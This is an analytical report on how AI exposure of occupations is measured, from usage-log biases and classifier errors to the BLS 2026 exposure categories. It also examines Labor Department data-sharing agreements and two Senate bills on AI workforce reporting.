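| Measure of exposure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Claude consumer conversations, first release | −0.12 |
| Claude consumer conversations, fifth release | −0.22 |
| Claude business use, fifth release | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot score | −0.19 |
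| Microsoft Copilot score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.11 |
| Anthropic combined score | −0.14 |
| Anthropic combined score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.01 |

Yin and Ogut report that, without the two reweighted measures, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. A researcher who used the fifth release of consumer data instead of the first would nearly double the apparent job loss.

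The paper describes the source of the conversations as the only change, but the measures are also built differently and cover different occupations. As a result, the number of observations in each regression ranges from 8.6 to 12.3 million.

A cleaner test applies the same combined formula and task ratings to Claude's consumer and business data. In all three releases that had both, the estimates were negative for consumer data (−0.08 to −0.10) and positive for business data (+0.02 to +0.06). Both kinds of data come from the same company and went through the same classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference in sign to the users.

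The test is convincing evidence that the source matters, but weaker evidence of a reversal. None of the three positive estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and business data gave negative estimates when used without the ratings. The classifier might also make different errors on requests from companies' software than on ordinary chats.

None of the estimates reliably shows how AI affects jobs. For six of the ten measures, employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022. Yin and Ogut use the regression to show how much the result depends on the data.

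### How the mix of users distorts exposure

Yin and Ogut describe the error in each occupation's score with one equation:

measured exposure = ψE + η + u

Here E is the occupation's true exposure, the share of its work that AI could do or help with. ψ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. η is the error that arises when people in an occupation use the platform for an unusual selection of their tasks, and u is random noise.

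Computer occupations account for 32 percent of Claude's consumer conversations but only 3.4 percent of US employment, so their ψ is about 9.5. Food preparation and serving accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment, so its ψ is about 0.08. If AI could help with 60 percent of computer work and 10 percent of food preparation, the true ratio would be 6 to 1, but the measured ratio would be about 700 to 1, assuming no other errors.

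This error is non-classical because ψ tends to be large where true exposure is high, so collecting more conversations from the same users would not remove it.

But programmers do use AI more than cooks, so a high ψ is not always an error. Yin and Ogut cite survey results in which 48 percent of computer workers used generative AI at work, compared with 12 percent in a group of service occupations that includes food preparation. That ratio is 4 to 1, while conversations per worker on Claude differ by about 120 to 1. Programmers may use AI more intensively or be especially likely to choose Claude, and the logs alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

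To correct for the mix of users, Yin and Ogut divide each score by ψ. This shrinks the employment estimate by 93 percent for the Anthropic combined score and by 42 percent for Copilot, whose mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's. They also apply the correction to a published result that links higher combined scores to slower job growth in government projections for 2024 to 2034. The difference in growth per standard deviation of exposure falls from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points.

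Dividing by ψ also removes real differences in how much occupations use AI, so these percentages do not measure how much of each estimate was wrong. Yin and Ogut note that if a measure consisted only of conversation shares, the correction would leave only the size of each occupation. Reweighting changes the most exposed occupations from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The new list may partly reflect how many people do these jobs.

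Disagreement also has sources other than an unrepresentative user base. When Yin and Ogut replaced the combined score with workers' own reports of AI use, higher use was associated with projected job growth that was 1.67 percentage points faster, whereas the published result had the opposite sign. The comparison covered only 270 occupations.

### The assumption behind the bounds

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range for the true effect. For the combined score, one standard deviation more exposure would lower employment by 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points.

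They assume that the selection of tasks within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as the selection of occupations, and does not change which of the two estimates is larger. They find this plausible because early users may choose the tasks where AI helps most, but say no one can verify it with current data releases.

Even if the assumption is true, the range may not contain the true effect. Suppose the true effect is zero and each of the two kinds of selection lowers the estimate by 0.05 points. The original estimate is then −0.10, and reweighting, which removes one bias, raises it to −0.05, so zero lies outside the range. The range would contain the true effect only if the remaining bias ran in the opposite direction from the one removed. The range is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the estimate is than of AI's effect on employment.

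### Classifying conversations without knowing the user's job

Anthropic measures work done with Claude using conversations that Claude itself classifies. Handa and colleagues checked 150 of these classifications by hand and found the broad group acceptable in 95 percent of cases and the final task in 86 percent. This was a lenient test, because they judged whether Claude's classification was acceptable instead of first classifying the conversation themselves. The conversations they checked also came from users who had sent feedback, and may not be typical.

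*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' data with an outside source, the Real-Time Population Survey. Workers in the survey see the ten most important activities in their occupation and report which ones they use generative AI for.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common activity | Editing documents | Designing computer systems | Gathering information | Directing an organisation's operations |
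| Its share of AI use | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Share of the ten most common activities | 53% | 46% | 61% | 22% |
| Correlation with the survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 | |
| Correlation of rankings with the survey | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 | |

The low correlations in the fourth row exaggerate the disagreement. In each comparison, a single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference from the survey, and the rankings agree better.

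The most likely cause is that an O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tidy a contract, O\*NET would count this as drafting legal documents. A classifier that has only the text may label it editing, which then counts towards occupations such as editor. Editing accounts for 15 percent of the OpenAI data, but only 2.4 percent of US workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it as a separate activity.

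The same problem may hide managers' use of AI for management. For the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic concludes that managers use Claude for other tasks, but the classifier may also miss the purpose of their requests. Directing an organisation's operations is the most common AI-assisted activity in the Real-Time Population Survey, but it makes up only 0.2 percent of Anthropic's data and almost none of OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

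The survey is an imperfect standard. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to edit contracts cannot report it if editing is not among the ten activities listed for lawyers. The survey also counts workers rather than conversations. The companies' rankings correlate more closely with one another (0.62 to 0.69) than with the survey, possibly because they share classification errors or because people ask different chatbots for similar things.

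None of this shows that a company's model classifies conversations in its maker's favour. Generic activities are too common in all three companies' data, which suggests that the cause is missing context. David Deming, one of the researchers who found the problem, also co-wrote OpenAI's study.

A direct test of the classifier would have people and a rival company's model classify the same conversations without seeing the original labels. Neither Handa and colleagues nor Bick and colleagues did this. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* found less use in education and more in protective services than Anthropic had, but it used different conversations, so the difference may not be due to the classifier.

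### Whether commercial interest affects the figures

None of these studies shows that Anthropic's commercial interest changed a published figure, and at least one revision went against that interest. Anthropic had estimated that widespread AI use could raise annual US productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. In January 2026 it lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks that Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The estimate fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points when Anthropic also accounted for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up.

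One unfavourable result does not rule out bias elsewhere, especially since candour can also help a company's reputation. Nor does the company always benefit from higher numbers, since heavy use may attract customers but heavy automation may alarm workers and legislators. Handa and colleagues classified 43 percent of conversations as automation and 57 percent as helping people do their own work. They counted repeatedly pasting error messages back to Claude as automation, although it could reasonably be called collaboration. Readers cannot know which alternatives the company tried, but Anthropic publishes enough data for critics to test some of them. Yin and Ogut, who declare no financial interest in their results, relied on its releases.

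### Scale, speed and detail

Logs cover far more activity than any survey. A round of the Real-Time Population Survey reaches about 5,000 people, and asking each of them about thousands of tasks would be impossible. Handa and colleagues sorted a million conversations among nearly 20,000 tasks. Logs also record what people did, so the results do not depend on their memory or on whether they admit to using AI.

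Since the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic has sampled conversations continuously and can follow use by the hour. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to nearly 50 percent at weekends. A quarterly survey would miss such changes. The tax peak is modest evidence that Anthropic's software recognises topics correctly, though it does not show that the index assigns them to the right occupations.

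Unlike surveys, usage logs leave out everyone who does not use the product. If conversations about bookkeeping double, more bookkeepers may have started using Claude, or the same ones may be using it twice as often.

Combining logs with surveys would help, and Yin and Ogut recommend it. Anthropic has linked its logs to a survey, but it surveyed only Claude users and left out those with fewer than five sessions during the study period. Women made up 12 percent of the linked sample. Researchers would learn more by surveying a random sample of workers, including those who never use AI, and asking permission to link their answers to their records at every AI company they use.

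## The US government's 2026 ranking of occupations by AI exposure

Usage records from two AI companies now feed into a US government ranking of occupations. On 27 August 2026, along with its job projections for 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. BLS combined five sets of scores that outside researchers had published and collected no new data. It offers the result mainly to people planning their careers, but state agencies may use it too. The California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes work to combine such measures with the state's own employment data.

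### From five scores to four categories

The five sources use different scales, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics converts each score to a percentile rank. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* defines the rank as the share of scores in the same source that are strictly lower. An occupation that scores above three quarters of the others gets 0.75. Ranks make the sources comparable but discard the size of the differences, so no rank would change if every occupation's exposure doubled.

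Some sources do not cover every occupation, so BLS imputed 211 of the 4,155 ranks it needed (831 occupations in five sources), using each occupation's ranks in the other sources and its broad occupational group. The imputed ranks are 5 percent of the total, but they all fall in 75 occupations, which lack nearly three of their five ranks on average. As with imputed prices, some of the agreement between sources about these occupations comes from the imputation.

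BLS then calculates two numbers for each occupation. The first is the median rank across three theoretical sources, which estimate what AI could do. The second is the median rank across two sources based on records of actual use, which equals the average of the two ranks. BLS plots each occupation as a point using these two numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby points into the four categories. The boundaries depend on where all the occupations lie, so "high" does not correspond to a fixed amount of exposure.

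### The Eloundou rubric

The best-known of the five sources comes largely from OpenAI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. For example, adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scores 1, reviewing a restaurant's financial transactions scores 0.5, and connecting heating equipment scores 0. With all tasks counted equally, an occupation's score is

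exposure = share of tasks scoring 1 + 0.5 × share of tasks scoring 0.5

If 20 percent of an occupation's tasks score 1 and half score 0.5, its exposure is 0.45.

People and GPT-4 both applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and Eloundou and colleagues warn that this group was not occupationally diverse. The contractors mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Their labels matched GPT-4's in 65.6 percent of cases, even though the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to human ones. GPT-4's own labels matched only 76 percent of the time across two versions of the rubric.

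The occupation scores come in six versions, three from people and three from GPT-4. The three versions in each set differ in whether tasks that need extra software count fully, half or not at all. BLS ranks the occupations on all six versions and takes each occupation's median rank, so human and GPT-4 judgements count equally in this source.

### What each source borrows

One of the other two theoretical sources, by the academics Felten, Raj and Seamans, is the least connected to the rest. They paid online survey respondents to judge whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024) by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, examines how ChatGPT's release affected the share prices of firms with exposed workers. The researchers applied the Eloundou rubric to the same 19,265 tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater.

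The two usage sources are Anthropic's combined score and Microsoft's Copilot score.

| Source | Made by | What did the rating | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Academics | Survey respondents | O\*NET abilities |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI staff | People and GPT-4 | O\*NET tasks |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Mostly academics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | O\*NET tasks, Eloundou rubric |
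| Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude | O\*NET tasks, Eloundou scores |
| *Working with AI* | Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | O\*NET work activities |

Employees of AI companies wrote most or all of three sources, and a fourth used an OpenAI model to do the rating. Only the survey by Felten, Raj and Seamans involved neither. There is no sign that any company shaped its scores with the government's ranking in mind, and the OpenAI scores came out three years before it. The overlap in the sources' methods is a better reason for concern than deliberate influence.

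Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 did not have to predict its own abilities when it rated tasks, because the rubric already described what language models can do. It only had to match tasks to that description, as a research assistant would. They also found that its labels varied less from run to run than labels varied between human raters. This is a reasonable defence against the objection that a model was judging itself. But because the model relied on the rubric's description, any error in that description affects the scores, however consistently the model applies it.

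The two sets of ratings differ. GPT-3.5 rated 22 percent of tasks at 0.5, while GPT-4 gave that rating to about 42 percent. Both rated about 14 percent at 1. But percentile ranks remove any general difference in how high the two models rate. They keep only the order of the occupations, which a common rubric would tend to make similar in both sets.

Anthropic's score borrows the Eloundou ratings themselves. For each task, it is

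task score = (1 if there are at least 100 work-related uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if the Eloundou score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation weight

The automation weight runs from 0.5, when people use Claude as a helper, to 1, when Claude does the task by itself. Because of the second factor, any task with an Eloundou score of 0 also gets 0 from Anthropic, even if thousands of people use Claude for it. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by Claude's own estimates of how long each one takes.

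This filter removes little of Claude's total usage. Anthropic found that only 3 percent of usage was on tasks with an Eloundou score of 0, which make up about 44 percent of tasks in GPT-4's ratings. The roughly 14 percent of tasks that score 1 account for 68 percent of usage. The 2023 ratings were therefore broadly right about where people would use language models. But most of Claude's usage comes from a few kinds of work, so the filter could still remove most of the recorded usage for some smaller occupations.

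The filter also makes the Eloundou ratings look better in later tests. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared pairs of tasks in which only one had a positive Anthropic score. That task had the higher Eloundou rating in 77 percent of pairs, with ties counted as half. But the filter prevented any task rated 0 from having a positive score, which accounts for part of this result. Among tasks that passed the filter, the figure was 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

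Microsoft's score has no such filter. It credits an occupation with a work activity if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use, and adjusts the credit for how often Copilot completed the request and how much of the activity it could handle. The score's correlation with the Eloundou scores is 0.73, which is better evidence for those scores than Anthropic's data can provide. However, GPT-4o's classification is rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its labels agreed with people's at 0.40, and people agreed with one another at 0.51.

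All five sources depend on O\*NET's description of each job. If O\*NET still lists tasks that paralegals gave up years ago, every source rates an outdated version of the job. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that O\*NET also has no separate occupations for data workers, such as those who label examples for training AI. Felten, Raj and Seamans used O\*NET's abilities instead of its tasks, which helps a little, but Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, cautions against treating their scores and the Eloundou scores as wholly independent when they agree. The two may agree for a reason that has little to do with AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* concludes that both largely capture how much thinking, as opposed to physical work, a job involves.

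### A median with two related sources

Taking the median is usually a good precaution, because one wildly wrong source cannot move the result far. Here it has a side effect. Let l be the lower and u the higher of an occupation's ranks from the two sources that share the Eloundou rubric, and let f be its rank from Felten, Raj and Seamans. Then

median = l if f < l, f if l ≤ f ≤ u, and u if f > u

The median always falls within the range of the two related sources, so the survey can only affect where in that range it falls. If the two sources give 0.25 and 0.30, the median is from 0.25 to 0.30, whatever the survey found.

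This is true of any two of the three, since the median of three values always lies between any two of them. When two independent sources nearly agree, the median should fall near them rather than the third. But two sources that use the same rubric will often agree even when the rubric is wrong.

In this invented example, inspection schedulers spend most of the day phoning building owners to arrange visits. In 2023, raters using the rubric decide that a language model cannot speed this up and score the main tasks 0. By 2025, companies are using Claude to arrange the visits. The table compares the occupation's ranks under the mistaken scores of 0 with the ranks it would have had under scores of 1.

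| | Main tasks scored 0 | Main tasks scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Eisfeldt | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Felten | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Theoretical median** | **0.30** | **0.75** |
| Anthropic | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Microsoft | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Usage median** | **0.35** | **0.65** |

One mistake lowers three of the five ranks and both medians. To a reader, low use would seem to confirm low theoretical exposure, although Anthropic's records showed heavy use before the filter removed it. The two sources with accurate ranks had no effect on the theoretical median and corrected only half of the error in the usage median.

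BLS could average the Eloundou and Eisfeldt ranks first, then average the result with the survey's rank. This would raise the theoretical rank in the first column from 0.30 to 0.49. But it would also give half the weight to a survey based on AI as it was in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it may not be an improvement for every occupation.

Good evidence supports combining exposure scores in general. Lund and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describe a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro that combined five older measures. No single measure predicted unemployment risk well, but together they explained 29.8 percent of its variation between occupations. The combination worked because the measures were only weakly correlated, some of them negatively. Adding a second source that uses the same rubric helps much less.

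### Credit for software that does not exist yet

The 0.5 in the Eloundou rubric is how much a task counts today if AI could speed it up only with software that no one has built yet. No data can settle what this value should be. *Who Counts as Exposed?* varied it from 0 to 1 to see how the number of exposed workers changed.

For the study, seven open models each rated all 18,796 occupation–task pairs in the current O\*NET, using a 2026 update of the rubric. The prompt included news and research passages about the task, facts about working conditions, and instructions to break the task into steps and judge it by the most time-consuming step. One published index averages the seven models' ratings equally, and another uses weights fitted to Claude usage. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with a score above 0.5.

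| Credit for tasks that need more software | Eloundou ratings by GPT-4 | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same GPT-4 ratings, the exposed share of workers could be 4 percent or 57 percent, depending on how much credit is given to tasks that AI could help with only if it had more software or could process images. The new indexes count more exposed workers than the Eloundou ratings when this credit is 0, and far fewer when it is 1. This is because most of the new models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, but they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the class that receives the credit, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent.

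The prompt mattered almost as much. Removing the added passages, facts and instructions raised the number of workers above 0.5 on the equally weighted index from 39.0 million to 69.0 million. Some occupations' scores also changed greatly between the Eloundou ratings and the fitted index. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Because the models, rubric and prompt had all changed, the study cannot identify which was responsible. It also included no human check of the labels.

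The seven models also provide fewer than seven independent ratings. Three are based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. In the fitted index, one Qwen model gets 51 percent of the weight and two other models get none. The Qwen model gets so much weight because it gave the lowest ratings, and more than nine tenths of tasks have an Anthropic score of zero.

BLS's method avoids part of the problem because it doesn't count workers above a fixed line, and its median of six Eloundou ranks includes versions with no credit, half credit and full credit. But the credit can change the order of occupations as well as their level of exposure. The rank correlation between the fitted index and the Eloundou ratings is 0.92 with half credit and 0.54 with none. Any total of "exposed" workers made by adding up BLS's two top categories therefore depends on both the credit and the clustering.

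### The same rubric with other rating models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the same tasks using the Eloundou rubric, so that only the rater changed. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57 percent.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that AI models' estimates of exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. One model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk and another put 51 percent. Percentile ranks would remove such differences in level, but Yin also reports that the models' rankings of occupations barely correlated. For example, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as much less so. Lund and colleagues note that the models disagreed most about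 supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

The scores' instability also affects research that uses them. When Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on employment, the size of the individual-level estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on the rating model. At county level, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's.

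A later test found much closer agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rate 17,951 occupation–task pairs with a different rubric. Two of the models averaged 29.2 and 29.8, and GLM-5.3 averaged 33.6. All three models' scores correlated at 0.91 or higher with the Eloundou scores.

The new rubric may be clearer, or newer models may be more alike, and the two tests cannot separate these explanations. But the high correlation comes mostly from easy cases. The rubric first screens out physical tasks, and among the remaining tasks, the correlation with the Eloundou scores was only 0.38 to 0.43. Both measures rank roofers as less exposed than accountants, but their rankings of office jobs agree much less, and someone choosing between two office careers would want to know how those jobs compare.

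### A loop through the job projections

BLS tends to project slower job growth for occupations with higher exposure. Anthropic treats this as some validation of its score, because labor market analysts derived the projections independently.

The projections were not entirely independent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that the agency's staff used the Felten scores, and later the Eloundou scores, to choose which occupations to study for AI's effects. They then adjusted the projections where they found convincing evidence. The Eloundou ratings thus influenced both the projections and, through the filter, Anthropic's score, which BLS has since made part of its own exposure ranking.

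The loop probably had little effect on Anthropic's result. The analysts made their adjustments cautiously, after separate research. Anthropic also found no correlation between the projections and the Eloundou scores alone, which should have been the easiest correlation to find if the scores had passed directly into the projections.

The same caution applies to the new release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* confirms that staff still use exposure estimates to decide which tasks and occupations to research first. If occupations in the "very high" category have slower projected growth, this would be weak evidence that exposure reduces employment, because analysts used exposure to help decide where to look for reductions.

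### How BLS qualifies the categories

BLS is open about how it made the ranking. It names all five sources and what rated the tasks in each, and it states that Eisfeldt and colleagues reuse the Eloundou framework and that Anthropic's score requires a positive Eloundou rating. Two of its three theoretical sources include human ratings. BLS warns that a model's classifications depend on the particular model and prompt, that the usage data may overrepresent early adopters, and that the theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. This last limitation now matters a great deal because AI agents can complete work that the 2023 raters had no reason to consider.

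It also states that the categories do not forecast employment or wages. They do not estimate productivity, the replacement of workers or the probability of AI adoption either, so a job in the "low" category is not necessarily safe.

BLS does not list the overlap between the sources as a limitation. The agency could measure much of the overlap's effect by recalculating the categories with one source left out at a time and publishing which occupations change category. Leaving out Eisfeldt and colleagues would show how much the second use of the rubric matters, and using an Anthropic score without the filter would show the rest of the rubric's influence. None of these recalculations would reveal an error in O\*NET, because every remaining source would still contain it.

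## Agreements for AI companies to supply labor data to the US government

BLS used scores that outside researchers had published for its exposure ranking. The Department of Labor, which includes BLS, now also wants data that companies have kept private. In August 2026, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reported that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with large technology firms to learn how businesses use AI. Two Senate bills would also have companies report to the department, voluntarily under one bill and as a legal requirement under the other.

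### The AI Workforce Hub and its partners

The department plans to combine the companies' data with the government's own in an AI Workforce Hub. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the hub and directed the department to work with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, hoped the hub would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. The hub had not launched as of July 2026.

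The 41 founding partners on the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* website include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Most of the others are not primarily AI developers. Walmart and PepsiCo are large employers, Indeed and LinkedIn (which Microsoft owns) run job sites, and Workday and UKG sell payroll and personnel software. AI usage data and payroll data are more useful together, because OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT but not whether their employer later cuts their job, and payroll records show that a job has gone but not why.

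In December 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggested ten companies for such agreements. Six became founding partners of the hub. The other four are the AI developers Anthropic and xAI, the payroll processor ADP and the labor data firm Revelio Labs. Without Anthropic, the hub lacks a company that already publishes some of the most detailed usage records.

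### What is public about the agreements

The department has named the partners, listed broad topics such as AI adoption, productivity and the demand for skills, and promised to make the findings public. It does not appear to have published the memorandums, so outsiders cannot tell which data each partner supplies or whether all 41 have signed one. Acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling named only OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon when he told Axios which companies were sharing data.

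It is also unclear who chooses the data. A company might send a finished table, or detailed records from which BLS makes its own. If it sends a table, the company has already decided how to count and classify the uses, as with the usage records that companies publish themselves. With detailed records, BLS could reclassify a sample and measure the errors. The department has published nothing that gives it a right to audit raw records.

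There is also no public sign that BLS has used data from the agreements in a statistic. Sonderling told senators in July that BLS would eventually "take this over", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China's teachings*. When the Senate confirmed Sonderling as labor secretary on 30 September, The New Republic's *Just How Bad Will Trump's New Labor Secretary Be?* found that the department's request for BLS to examine data on AI and the workforce had so far produced little.

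Until the department publishes the terms, outsiders cannot judge how much weight the hub's findings deserve. The terms may be good, and could include strict audit rights.

### The case for company data

Sonderling told Axios that "the government does not have the data," which is largely true. The Census Bureau's regular business survey cannot track thousands of separate tasks, and BLS does not yet ask about AI in its time-use survey, whereas AI companies already have records.

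The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants to link AI companies' anonymised usage statistics to employment, pay and hiring by occupation. If AI use for bookkeeping doubled in March and payroll records showed firms hiring fewer bookkeepers from April, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would know within weeks to investigate that occupation. The pattern would not prove that AI was the cause, since a tax change or a weak economy could also reduce hiring. The foundation also recommends new questions in federal surveys and a small group of independent experts to analyse the combined data, so it does not want company records to replace official ones.

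The Federal Reserve also wants faster data. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep pace with the economy, and in the summer of 2026 he launched a task force on new sources that could give policymakers more current data. Even a rough early warning of falling employment would be useful to the Fed if a BLS survey later confirmed or corrected it. If the company data were the only series, an error in them could lead the Fed to set the wrong interest rate.

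### A voluntary bill and a mandatory one

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced both reporting bills with Republican senators. He introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* with Ted Budd and the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) with Josh Hawley.

| | Workforce Transparency Act (S.4476) | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S.3108) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 30 April 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
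| Who reports | AI providers and their business customers, if they choose | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies |
| What they report | AI use by type of task, place, age group and time | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining substantially due to AI |
| Timing | Data at least 91 days old when submitted | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Enforcement | Court order against knowing misrepresentation | No penalty stated |

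Under S.4476, companies would submit only aggregated data. The department would combine this data in a public database without attributing figures to individual companies, and the original submissions would be exempt from freedom of information requests. These rules would protect customers' privacy and might persuade more companies to take part. They would also prevent outside researchers from checking one company's figures against another source.

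The Labor Department could seek an injunction against a company that knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data. To show misrepresentation, the department would normally need to compare the submission with the company's own records, but the bill gives it no power to inspect them. A company that leaves out unflattering data has not necessarily misrepresented anything, since the bill calls for each kind of data only "as reasonably feasible".

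FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters of S.4476. Their support is understandable, because reporting would be voluntary and they would not be asked to count lost jobs. But some other supporters worry about job losses. In Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI puts AI-driven layoffs at more than 100,000 and calls the bill an important first step.

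Budd wants "real-time data", but his bill, S.4476, would accept only data that is at least three months old. The mandatory bill would be faster, requiring the department to publish its summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of the quarter. At that point, companies could not yet submit data for the quarter's last month under S.4476.

The Senate referred both bills to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In July 2026, the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* still listed S.4476 there. The mandatory bill gained a companion in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026). Neither proposal appears to have left committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

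### How true reports can give a wrong average

Suppose the government asks five firms, each with 1,000 workers, how many jobs they have cut because of AI, and the two with the largest cuts do not reply.

| Firm | Jobs cut because of AI | Reports to the government |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | Yes |
| C | 20 | Yes |
| D | 120 | No |
| E | 150 | No |

The three firms that report, A, B and C, have cut 30 of 3,000 jobs, or 1 percent. All five firms together have cut 300 of 5,000, or 6 percent. An auditor could check every record from A, B and C and find no mistakes, and the average would still be five percentage points too low.

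If firms with large job cuts decline to share their data, the remaining data will be biased in the same way as a survey with missing answers. Recruiting more firms would not reduce this bias if those with large cuts still declined.

Selective reporting can reverse a trend. If C had cut 100 jobs and also decided not to report, the published average would have fallen to 0.5 percent while the true average rose to 7.6 percent.

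The *Policy Backgrounder* published in May 2026 by the Conference Board, a business membership organisation, warned that firms with more sensitive effects on their workforce might decline to share data. No published evidence shows that this has happened at the hub. Payroll companies could reduce the problem, because their records may include workers at firms that would never volunteer a report on AI layoffs. Payroll companies' customers are not a random sample of employers, but an employer's choice of payroll program probably has little to do with whether it is replacing staff with AI.

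S.4476 concerns AI use rather than layoffs, but companies could be selective there too. A provider whose customers mostly hand over whole tasks could decline to take part, while one whose customers mostly want help with their own work joined. The bill's list of suggested data omits this distinction between automation and assistance, although Anthropic already publishes figures on it.

Federal agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" against a company that refused to supply data. This keeps the scheme voluntary in practice, since a company might otherwise fear losing government contracts. Statisticians would still have to allow for the possibility that the companies that refused differ from those that took part. The bill does not address this, but the ban should not prevent it, because allowing for a difference across the whole group implies nothing adverse about any particular company.

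### What a defined population adds

A statutory survey starts with a list of who should answer. Under the mandatory bill, the list would include every publicly traded company and federal agency, and the department would decide by regulation which private companies to add. If D and E did not report, BLS would know that two of five firms were missing and could contact them.

BLS could also calculate how wrong the average might be. Suppose other records showed that neither missing firm had cut more than 20 percent of its jobs. Total cuts would then be between 30 and 430, so the true average would be between 0.6 and 8.6 percent. That range is wide, but it includes the correct 6 percent, and readers would know not to rely on the 1 percent. If firms volunteered their data, BLS could calculate such a range only after deciding which firms the figure should represent.

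Companies' answers could be wrong even with a complete list. Under the mandatory bill, companies would report layoffs "substantially due" to AI, but a firm that adopts AI while reorganising may not know how many qualify. Some managers might blame weak sales to avoid criticism, while others might credit AI to impress investors. A translation agency that closes because its customers have switched to chatbots might report no AI layoffs, since it did not replace anyone with AI itself. The bill states no penalty, so some companies might not report at all.

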